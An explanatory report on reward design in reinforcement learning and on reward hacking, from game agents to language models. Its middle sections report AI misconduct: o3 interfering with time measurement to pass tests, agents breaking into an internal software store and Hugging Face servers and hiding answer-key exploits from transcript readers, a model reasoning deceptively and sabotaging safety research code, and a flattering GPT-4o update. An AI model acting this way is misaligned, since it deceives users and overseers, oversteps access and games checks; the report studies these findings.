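Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that makes training software, described other ways to obtain a standard in the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Seeing what went wrong after an attempt is often easier than specifying success in advance, so Brown suggests having several models examine finished attempts and turning the faults they agree on into rubric questions. Another method works backwards from a document. A model writes a question from the document, other models confirm that the document answers it, and the training task is to find that answer without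 being given the document. This produces a checkable reward, but it replaces open-ended research with a search for a known answer.

A reward can even come without any written standard. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a prototype that trains a model to write social media posts. The prototype multiplies a new post's similarity to each old post by the old post's success score, and uses the highest result as the reward. A similarity of 0.8 to a post with a success score of 0.9 would give 0.72. The success scores adjust for how much response an author usually gets, but a post can still score well because of good timing or because it started an argument, and the reward would favour new posts similar to it in either case.

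### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a long public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because it sets out the intended behaviour and leaves the training method open. The Spec's main readers are people, including OpenAI's staff, who use it to debate what the models should do. The reward is then one of several tools for producing behaviour that the company has defined in prose.

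The Spec combines fixed rules with defaults that users and developers can override. OpenAI says that a capable model can often work out what to do in maths from the goal alone, but that telling it to "be helpful and safe" isn't enough, because people disagree about what is helpful or safe and greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-off to make. A written rule at least gives people something specific to dispute.

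In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made the change because models increasingly face situations their instructions don't cover. Faithfulness means following a person's intent rather than obeying instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which a model comparing job offers may use the person's earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, provided it states this assumption and lets the person correct it.

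Such a description can differ greatly from a simple reward, as another example shows. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify. The model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user wants to pay. A verifier that checked only whether the airline had cancelled the fee would give the lie a reward of 1 and the honest attempt a reward of 0.

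Some of the guidance also concerns more than one reply. A user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless the user explicitly asks for a partisan view. More generally, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. To test this, a grader would need to see the reply to the same question without the user's history.

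OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version or teach something that conflicts with it, and no training set covers every situation. A model can also give the right replies in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The company tests compliance with a set of scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible. In October it said it was exploring new training methods to help models learn the values behind the rules.

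Examples matter in a document like the Model Spec because they show where a principle stops applying. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several principles already support the answers in many of the new examples, so they give little help when principles conflict. The airline example may be one of these, since lying about a death is wrong on almost any reading. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character. A grader can check a single reply against a rule such as "do not invent a bereavement", but it would have to see a model's behaviour in many different situations to judge its character.

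## How did reward hacking change between games and language models?

Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing the intended task. Training can cause it when the reward differs from the task. Game-playing agents hacked rewards by stumbling on quirks in the score, whereas some language models now do it after reasoning explicitly about how a program will grade them.

### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not directly for progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other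 boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked properly. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so it had included the game in a racing benchmark. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent toward a goal. Without discounting, shaping is safe if each situation has a fixed number and the extra reward for a move is the new situation's number minus the old one's. A boat that gained 3 points by moving forward would then lose 3 by moving back, and a full lap of the lagoon would earn nothing, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap.

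OpenAI suggested imitating human players, or having people judge the agent's behaviour, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Both ideas later became standard in language model training. In the same post, OpenAI also warned that a neural network supplying the reward might give high scores to behaviour that matches no sensible goal.

### Errors in learned rewards

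Training on human feedback could also fail because of a simple coding error. While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 on human preferences, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, so PPO trained the model to write the text that labellers would rate worst. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, though its text remained fluent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

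This was a bug in the reward rather than a policy exploiting a loophole, but it shows how much a learned reward contains. Reversing the score in Breakout would produce an agent that misses the ball, but a reward model has also learned what people find objectionable, so the same process that trains a language model to be helpful can instead train it to produce objectionable text.

Usually the sign is right and the errors are small, which makes them harder to notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured what happens when a policy trains on a slightly wrong reward model for a long time. Human judges would have had to provide an enormous number of labels, so the team used a large "gold-standard" reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, trained policies on those models, and then checked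 each policy against the gold standard.

As training went on, the gold score rose, levelled off and fell, although the policy kept getting better scores from the reward model it was trained on. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the trained policy and the model it started as, and $R$ is the gain over that model. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. A larger $b$ means that errors in the reward model eat into the gain sooner.

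The slope of the curve is $a - b \log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gain is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Someone watching only the reward model's score would have no reason to stop at 2.7. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, adding a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, did not increase the true reward for a given KL divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

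*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The logarithmic formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the logarithm. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

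It is also hard to predict where the peak will be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for its effect. A laboratory therefore can't use the formula to work out how many more comparisons to buy. People are also less consistent than a gold-standard network, so the curve for real preferences may be messier.

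### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

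Users can enjoy a reply that does them no good, and they rate it before finding out, so their ratings may not measure helpfulness better than a hired labeller's opinion does. OpenAI's usual tests of a new model looked fine, and users in a trial seemed to like it. The trial was unlikely to expose the model's fault, since it measured roughly the same thing as the reward. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

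### Gaming the tests

Verifiers were meant to prevent reward hacking, and DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for R1-Zero because policies learn to exploit reward models. A program that compares a number with an answer key leaves little to exploit. But a coding agent may be able to change what the tests measure, because it works on a computer, sometimes the same one that holds the tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 30.4 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, compared with 0.7 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. The rate was probably higher on the research tasks because the model could see the program that scored it. On one task that asked for faster code, o3 interfered with how time was measured. METR asked o3 ten times whether such a strategy was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

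The model was not being trained during these tests, so it received no reward for cheating. It had apparently carried the habit over from training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* examined how such habits form using four small games, each with a different loophole. In one, the model could tamper with the reward, and in another it graded itself. The paper reports that models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

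Closing one loophole may lead an agent to look for another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

The most serious cases came in the summer of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. They figured out how the system generated the answer keys to their tasks, then spent days working on a way to hide this from humans reading their transcripts. In July, agents got into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

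Hindustan Times blames reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program that checks only the final answer rewards dishonest methods as strongly as honest ones. That is plausible, but there may be other causes. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause when it assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. Its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a security exercise with no legitimate solution to test whether a model will stop or break the rules.

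### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in a language model can spread beyond the tasks where it was learned, whereas the boat's stayed within its game. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments with known weaknesses.

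Other kinds of misbehaviour increased at about the point in training when the model learned to cheat. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in half of its responses, planning to look well behaved while hiding other aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

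Preventing the cheating and making safety training more varied both reduced the model's other misbehaviour. A third, stranger remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which the model is told in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Pretraining probably explains this. In human writing, people who cheat when they shouldn't often do other bad things too, so training a model to cheat may also strengthen those other traits. If the prompt permits the shortcut, taking it implies much less about the model's character. A boat-racing network has no such associations, and written instructions could not have changed what it learned.

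Other work has found that cheating spreads much less to other bad behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a large and varied set of coding environments where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat without becoming badly behaved in general. Both the models and the environments differed from Anthropic's, so it is hard to say which difference explains the result.

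An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 suggests that reward hacking may stay confined to situations that look graded. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but it would do both if the prompt mentioned grading and the grader was clearly visible.

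*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's discussion of the experiment, adds that the model had made no unauthorised cyberattacks before it learned to cheat. That makes reward hacking a likely cause of the summer's incidents, though Hacker Opus was trained on unusually bad environments. Anthropic also expects reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter.

### Does a model pursue its reward?

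Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained with reward do not necessarily want reward. By this argument, the boat did not necessarily want points. In a policy gradient, reward only determines how strongly each update raises or lowers the probability of what the policy did. If a person rewards a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever processing led the robot to the bin. That processing is probably about rubbish and bins, and the robot may not come to care about the reward itself.

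Many game agents were trained on a reward without learning to pursue it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right rather than to pursue the coin or the reward. DQN is a partial exception because it chose actions by their estimated return, but it could not represent the program that calculated the reward, let alone interfere with it.

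Turner's argument is about what training guarantees, and it doesn't rule out a model learning to pursue reward if doing so worked well. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, treats a reward-seeking motivation as one of many patterns that training might select. A model with this motivation favours whichever action it predicts will lead to high reward. On this view, experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has it.

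### Reversing a model's beliefs about its grader

The experiment is difficult because a model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score will usually do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. To measure the effect on a harmless habit of coding style, they proceeded as follows:

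1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about a fictional world where the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents. None of them describes how AI models behave, so the copy has no behaviour to imitate.
3. Swap the two preferences and fine-tune a second copy.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use each style.

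If both copies follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking to that extent. The test sets the grader against users because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users like whatever the grader likes. The team first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party. The method mostly identified the right party, but three of four tests failed to show that the version trained to please users favored them over the grader.

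They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from an o3 training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding habits and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the grader's preference conflicted with another party's, later checkpoints followed the grader's more, on average across 14 coding tests. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that did not involve the grader.

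In a test with a more serious choice, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two goals.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty |
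|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For coding habits, Højmark and colleagues compare such rates in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds make large changes easier to see when rates are near 0 or 100 per cent. On that scale, the gap in the promise test grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, shows a similar pattern.

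Training a model to cheat also increased its shift towards the grader's preference. On one coding habit, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

The o3 results show that reward can become something close to a policy's goal. This is consistent with Turner, who denied only that it does so automatically. A policy that had merely acquired useful habits would be unlikely to reverse its behaviour when the fictional grader's preferences changed. There are other possible explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, but Højmark and colleagues checked several and thought none sufficient. The increase was uneven, with mixed results on two of the four main tests. The released o3 also had safety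 training that these checkpoints lacked.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The usual way to correct an unintended behavior is to vary the training. If the coin appears in different places, the agent can't reliably reach it by running to the right. More variety may not correct reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly predicts what each grader will reward gets high reward in every training environment, so training doesn't change its behavior.

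Training on more varied environments might even make reward hacking worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

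For example, suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 rewarded attempts. A habit that helps in only one environment would be reinforced about 1,000 times if the attempts were split evenly among 10 environments, but only about 10 times if they were split among 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, so it could be reinforced up to 10,000 times in either case.

How often the model seeks reward before training also matters. *Physics of RL* combines this frequency with the variety in training in a toy model, where enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even when it is very rare at the start. The boundary between reward-seeking becoming dominant and not becoming dominant is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. This is still a hypothesis about real models. The o3 results are consistent with it, but Højmark and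 colleagues did not vary how diverse the training was.

A trait can also spread without contributing to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. Both correct answers mention the grader, and so does one of the wrong ones. The covariance between mentioning the grader and earning the reward is 2/8 − (2/8 × 3/8), or about 0.16. Because it is positive, training tends to make such mentions more common, even if they did nothing to produce the right answers. In experiments with small models, traits that correlated with reward became more common, and a trait that no answer displayed could not change.

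### What knowledge of graders changes

A network trained from random weights on CoastRunners could discover the lagoon only by going there. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about exams, software tests and people who cheat on both, so the idea of satisfying a grader is available to it before reinforcement learning begins. It can also apply that idea to a task it has never seen. In one example from the o3 run, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model disregarded the user's request.

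OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more during training about whether a task was a test and how it might be graded. Some of this reasoning never appears in the text a model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is fairly direct evidence that the representation was helping it score.

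Commentators disagree about how much reward hacking matters in ordinary use. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, as summarised by Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. In this account, a reflex, such as a clickbait writing style, carries over from training to everyday conversations. An elaborate plan to find the answer key makes sense only when there is one, so it may stay within graded tasks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that models treat people more like graders who use a rubric, whom they can flatter but not hack. If so, the GPT-4o update may be a better guide to what users will encounter than the break-in at Hugging Face.

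Reward-seeking is also harder to measure when a model knows about graders. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward it. In another case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

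## Did the centre of the field really move, and who disputes the direction?

Between 2017 and 2025, researchers who had trained game-playing agents went to work on language models, and companies that built language models began to devote much more of their computing to reinforcement learning. The change in computing is easier to measure. Counts of conference papers can help track the researchers' move, but they count a small university experiment the same as a training run that costs millions of dollars, and the leading laboratories publish little about their largest runs.

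### Computing spent after pretraining

Reinforcement learning started as a small part of language model training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for all of post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still described spending on the new reinforcement learning stage as "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise.

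The balance between pretraining and post-training changed because training of the kind behind o1 gave better returns. Epoch AI estimates that from about September 2024, tripling the computing for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining. The new methods also let a developer match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match what previously took $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5 probably used less training computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) goes further, claiming that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so the gains came from what followed pretraining.

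Computing for reinforcement learning can grow very fast from such a small base, but only for a while. In the first half of 2025, the reasoning stage of training typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 arithmetic operations, while training xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10^26 in total, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of pretraining's computing and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites, it matches pretraining after eight months. It can then grow only about as fast as the company's total computing. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out this limit in May 2025.

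Two months later, xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, puts the increase over Grok 3 at tenfold. xAI had also extended its checkable training data from mostly maths and code to many other subjects.

Reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" could mean using as many calculations as pretraining or as much chip time. These measures differ because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate answers one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently than processing existing text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining reaches 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's top speed and reinforcement learning 5 to 20 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning would perform half as many calculations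 as pretraining in the same chip time.

*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more computing than pretraining had. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says "additional training and RL" made up 85 per cent of the total computing used to train the model. The additional training probably includes further training to predict code, so reinforcement learning's own share is lower. Because Cursor specialises in post-training and took its base model from Moonshot AI, its figures are a poor guide to laboratories that do their own pretraining.

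All these ratios describe final training runs, and Epoch AI has found that such runs are a small part of what companies spend on computing for research and development. A larger share of the computing also does not mean an equally large share of the improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and that this improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens per answer. At that rate, matching the gain from about 100 times as many tokens would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

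### Demand for training environments

Scale AI sells training data and environments to companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple. In February 2026 its head of product for agents, Chetan Rane, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, compared with "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). These figures are a supplier's rough estimate of its own orders, so they don't show how much laboratories spend on environments in total or how many they build themselves.

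The work is laborious. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, builders must reproduce almost every step a customer might take. Rane says skills carry over to new situations to some extent but with "fundamental limitations", and that laboratories have begun to specialise, some in coding and others in business or consumer tasks. This looks like a milder form of the problem DeepMind had when every Atari game needed its own network.

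### Researchers who moved

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, cites several works by people who moved from games or robots to language models. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2016 AlphaGo paper, the Dota 2 paper and "Let's Verify Step by Step". John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, worked on InstructGPT. Jerry Tworek helped train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019 and later helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models.

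Some of them have since moved again. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to look for approaches beyond language models, and that Tworek left OpenAI to found Core Automation. Tworek thinks a model will remain limited as long as it can't keep learning while in use. These few well-known careers show that researchers did not all move in the same direction, but they can't show what proportion moved.

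### Work that stayed outside language models

Research on games continued after language models began to get most of the press attention. In 2022, the year of InstructGPT, researchers published one agent that mastered Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, and another that beat champion drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo. Theoretical work continued too, as Belomestny and colleagues' 2026 survey of the mathematics of reinforcement learning shows. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that in 2025 Junhyuk Oh, who had led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

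At the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Sutton presented a design for an agent that does not start from a language model. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises it. The agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it, and every part of the system keeps learning. The agent also learns a separate step size for each weight, which sets how far an update moves that weight. It keeps inventing longer units of action and more abstract ways to describe situations. Sutton complains in his summary that AI has largely "lost its way" as it has become a huge industry.

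### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton agree that the field moved, and they think it gave up something valuable. They divide recent AI into eras of simulation, human data and experience. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us* puts AlphaGo in the first era and starts the second with GPT-3 and the third with AlphaProof in 2024. A chart in Silver and Sutton's essay shows the share of the field's effort and computing that went to reinforcement learning over these eras, but it is a sketch of their view of the history and is not based on counts.

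Their main worry is a ceiling on what agents can learn. If a person decides which of two answers is better, the agent can't discover a strategy that the person fails to appreciate. AlphaZero had no such judge, and it found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. But it could learn this way only because the game was a closed problem with an exact reward. Silver and Sutton want to combine AlphaZero's ability to discover things with the breadth of language models, and they propose four changes:

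| Part of training | Usual practice with language models | Proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Short, separate episodes | One stream lasting months or years, with learning throughout | A health assistant that follows a person's sleep and exercise |
| Actions and observations | Mostly text exchanged with a user | Direct use of software, sensors and machines | A science agent that operates a robotic arm in a laboratory |
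| Reward | A judgement of the output in advance of its results | Measurements of what happened | A language tutor rewarded by the student's exam results |
| Planning | Reasoning that imitates human thought | Predicting the effects of its own actions | Estimating how suggesting a gym would change a user's heart rate |

Coding agents already do some of this, since they run programs and get rewards from tests. But an agent that fixes a bug usually starts the next one with the same weights, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the fix still works a year later.

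Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" if it measures results, and people can still provide one. For example, someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it does not, because the expert is judging in advance.

People want different things from an assistant, so no single measurement will do as a reward for all of them. The essay suggests a network that turns many measurements into one number and changes in response to the user. In symbols, the aim is

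$$\max_w\ U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t r_w(o_t)\right]$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent measures at time $t$, $r_w$ is a reward function with adjustable settings $w$, $\pi_w$ is the best policy under that reward, and $U$ is how satisfied the user is with it. The agent raises the reward, while the user's feedback adjusts what the reward measures.

Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the reward is 0.8 times the change in exercise plus 0.2 times the change in sleep. A harsh plan raises exercise by 10 points and lowers sleep by 5, which earns 7. A gentler plan raises both by 4 and earns 4, so the agent chooses the harsh one. The user then reports being exhausted, and the weights change to 0.4 for exercise and 0.6 for sleep. Now the harsh plan earns 1 and the gentle one still earns 4.

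This works if the user notices that something is wrong. Users are more likely to miss flattery than exhaustion, and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in a trial partly because users liked it. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes likes and profits, which an agent could raise in many harmful ways. They argue that people could correct a bad reward step by step, as they do when employees game a target, but admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

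Silver and Sutton argue for planning with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past these ideas by making predictions and testing them. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to have a world model, which predicts an action's consequences and improves when the prediction is wrong.

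David Silver and Richard Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) acknowledges that agents working alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in, and that thinking less like a human would make them harder to interpret. But experiments in the physical world take time, which might slow an AI system's self-improvement.

### Sutton's case against language models

In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that language models are the wrong place to start. He argues that a pretrained model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen if it does something. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction has no effect on the text that comes next. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right or wrong thing to do, and so no right answer to check what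 the model has learned against. He concludes that what it has learned can't be prior knowledge, because a prior is an initial belief about the truth.

This describes pretraining fairly well, but reinforcement learning then gives the model a reward, which defines a right answer. Patel made roughly this objection, pointing out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but argued that mathematics is mostly about computing the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned by experience. By that standard, even the new theorems OpenAI's models proved in autumn 2026 would not settle the argument.

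The claim about priors is weaker, because AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent started from policies trained only by imitation, and those policies were still useful priors for reinforcement learning.

Sutton's other argument is historical. In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that methods built on human knowledge lose out to methods that make better use of growing computing power. Language models use enormous amounts of computing, but they also depend on human text, which is limited. Sutton concedes that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and move beyond it, but says that in practice they get locked into it and others overtake them. AlphaGo and AlphaZero fit this pattern, but AlphaStar, which relied on human games, has not so far.

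Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton sees infants waving their hands and trying things without being shown which muscles to move, and he thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied that hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that each generation has to copy the skill from the last. Sutton agreed that this happens but called it a small addition to trial and error. A comment on the forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that they were talking about different things, because Patel had science and engineering in mind and Sutton had infants.

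### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton, who wrote the essay, now both have companies working on its ideas. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Silver had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), an announcement from its law firm, Cooley. This was Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first substantial investment). Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led it, and SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the other investors. Google also develops the Gemini language models, so its investment looks more like a hedge than a move away from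 language models.

The company's stated aim is a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Oh now runs its reinforcement learning work, and two other AlphaStar researchers, Wojciech Czarnecki and Chris Apps, have joined.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with a former student, Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". The lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Sutton and Javed think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent would need to update its approximations constantly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, a larger role than he gave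 them in the 2025 interview.

### The case for starting from a pretrained model

Many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still expect much more progress from language models. Yao's account of why games did not lead to general agents is one argument for this view, since it treats language pretraining as the missing ingredient. Karpathy makes a similar point in the 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, which MarketNews reproduces. Animals are born with abilities that evolved over a very long time. Nobody is going to rerun evolution for a neural network, but pretraining is a practical way to give it a starting point for reinforcement learning, so Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". The result is a different kind of thing from an animal, and Willison quotes Karpathy calling such systems "ghosts or spirits".

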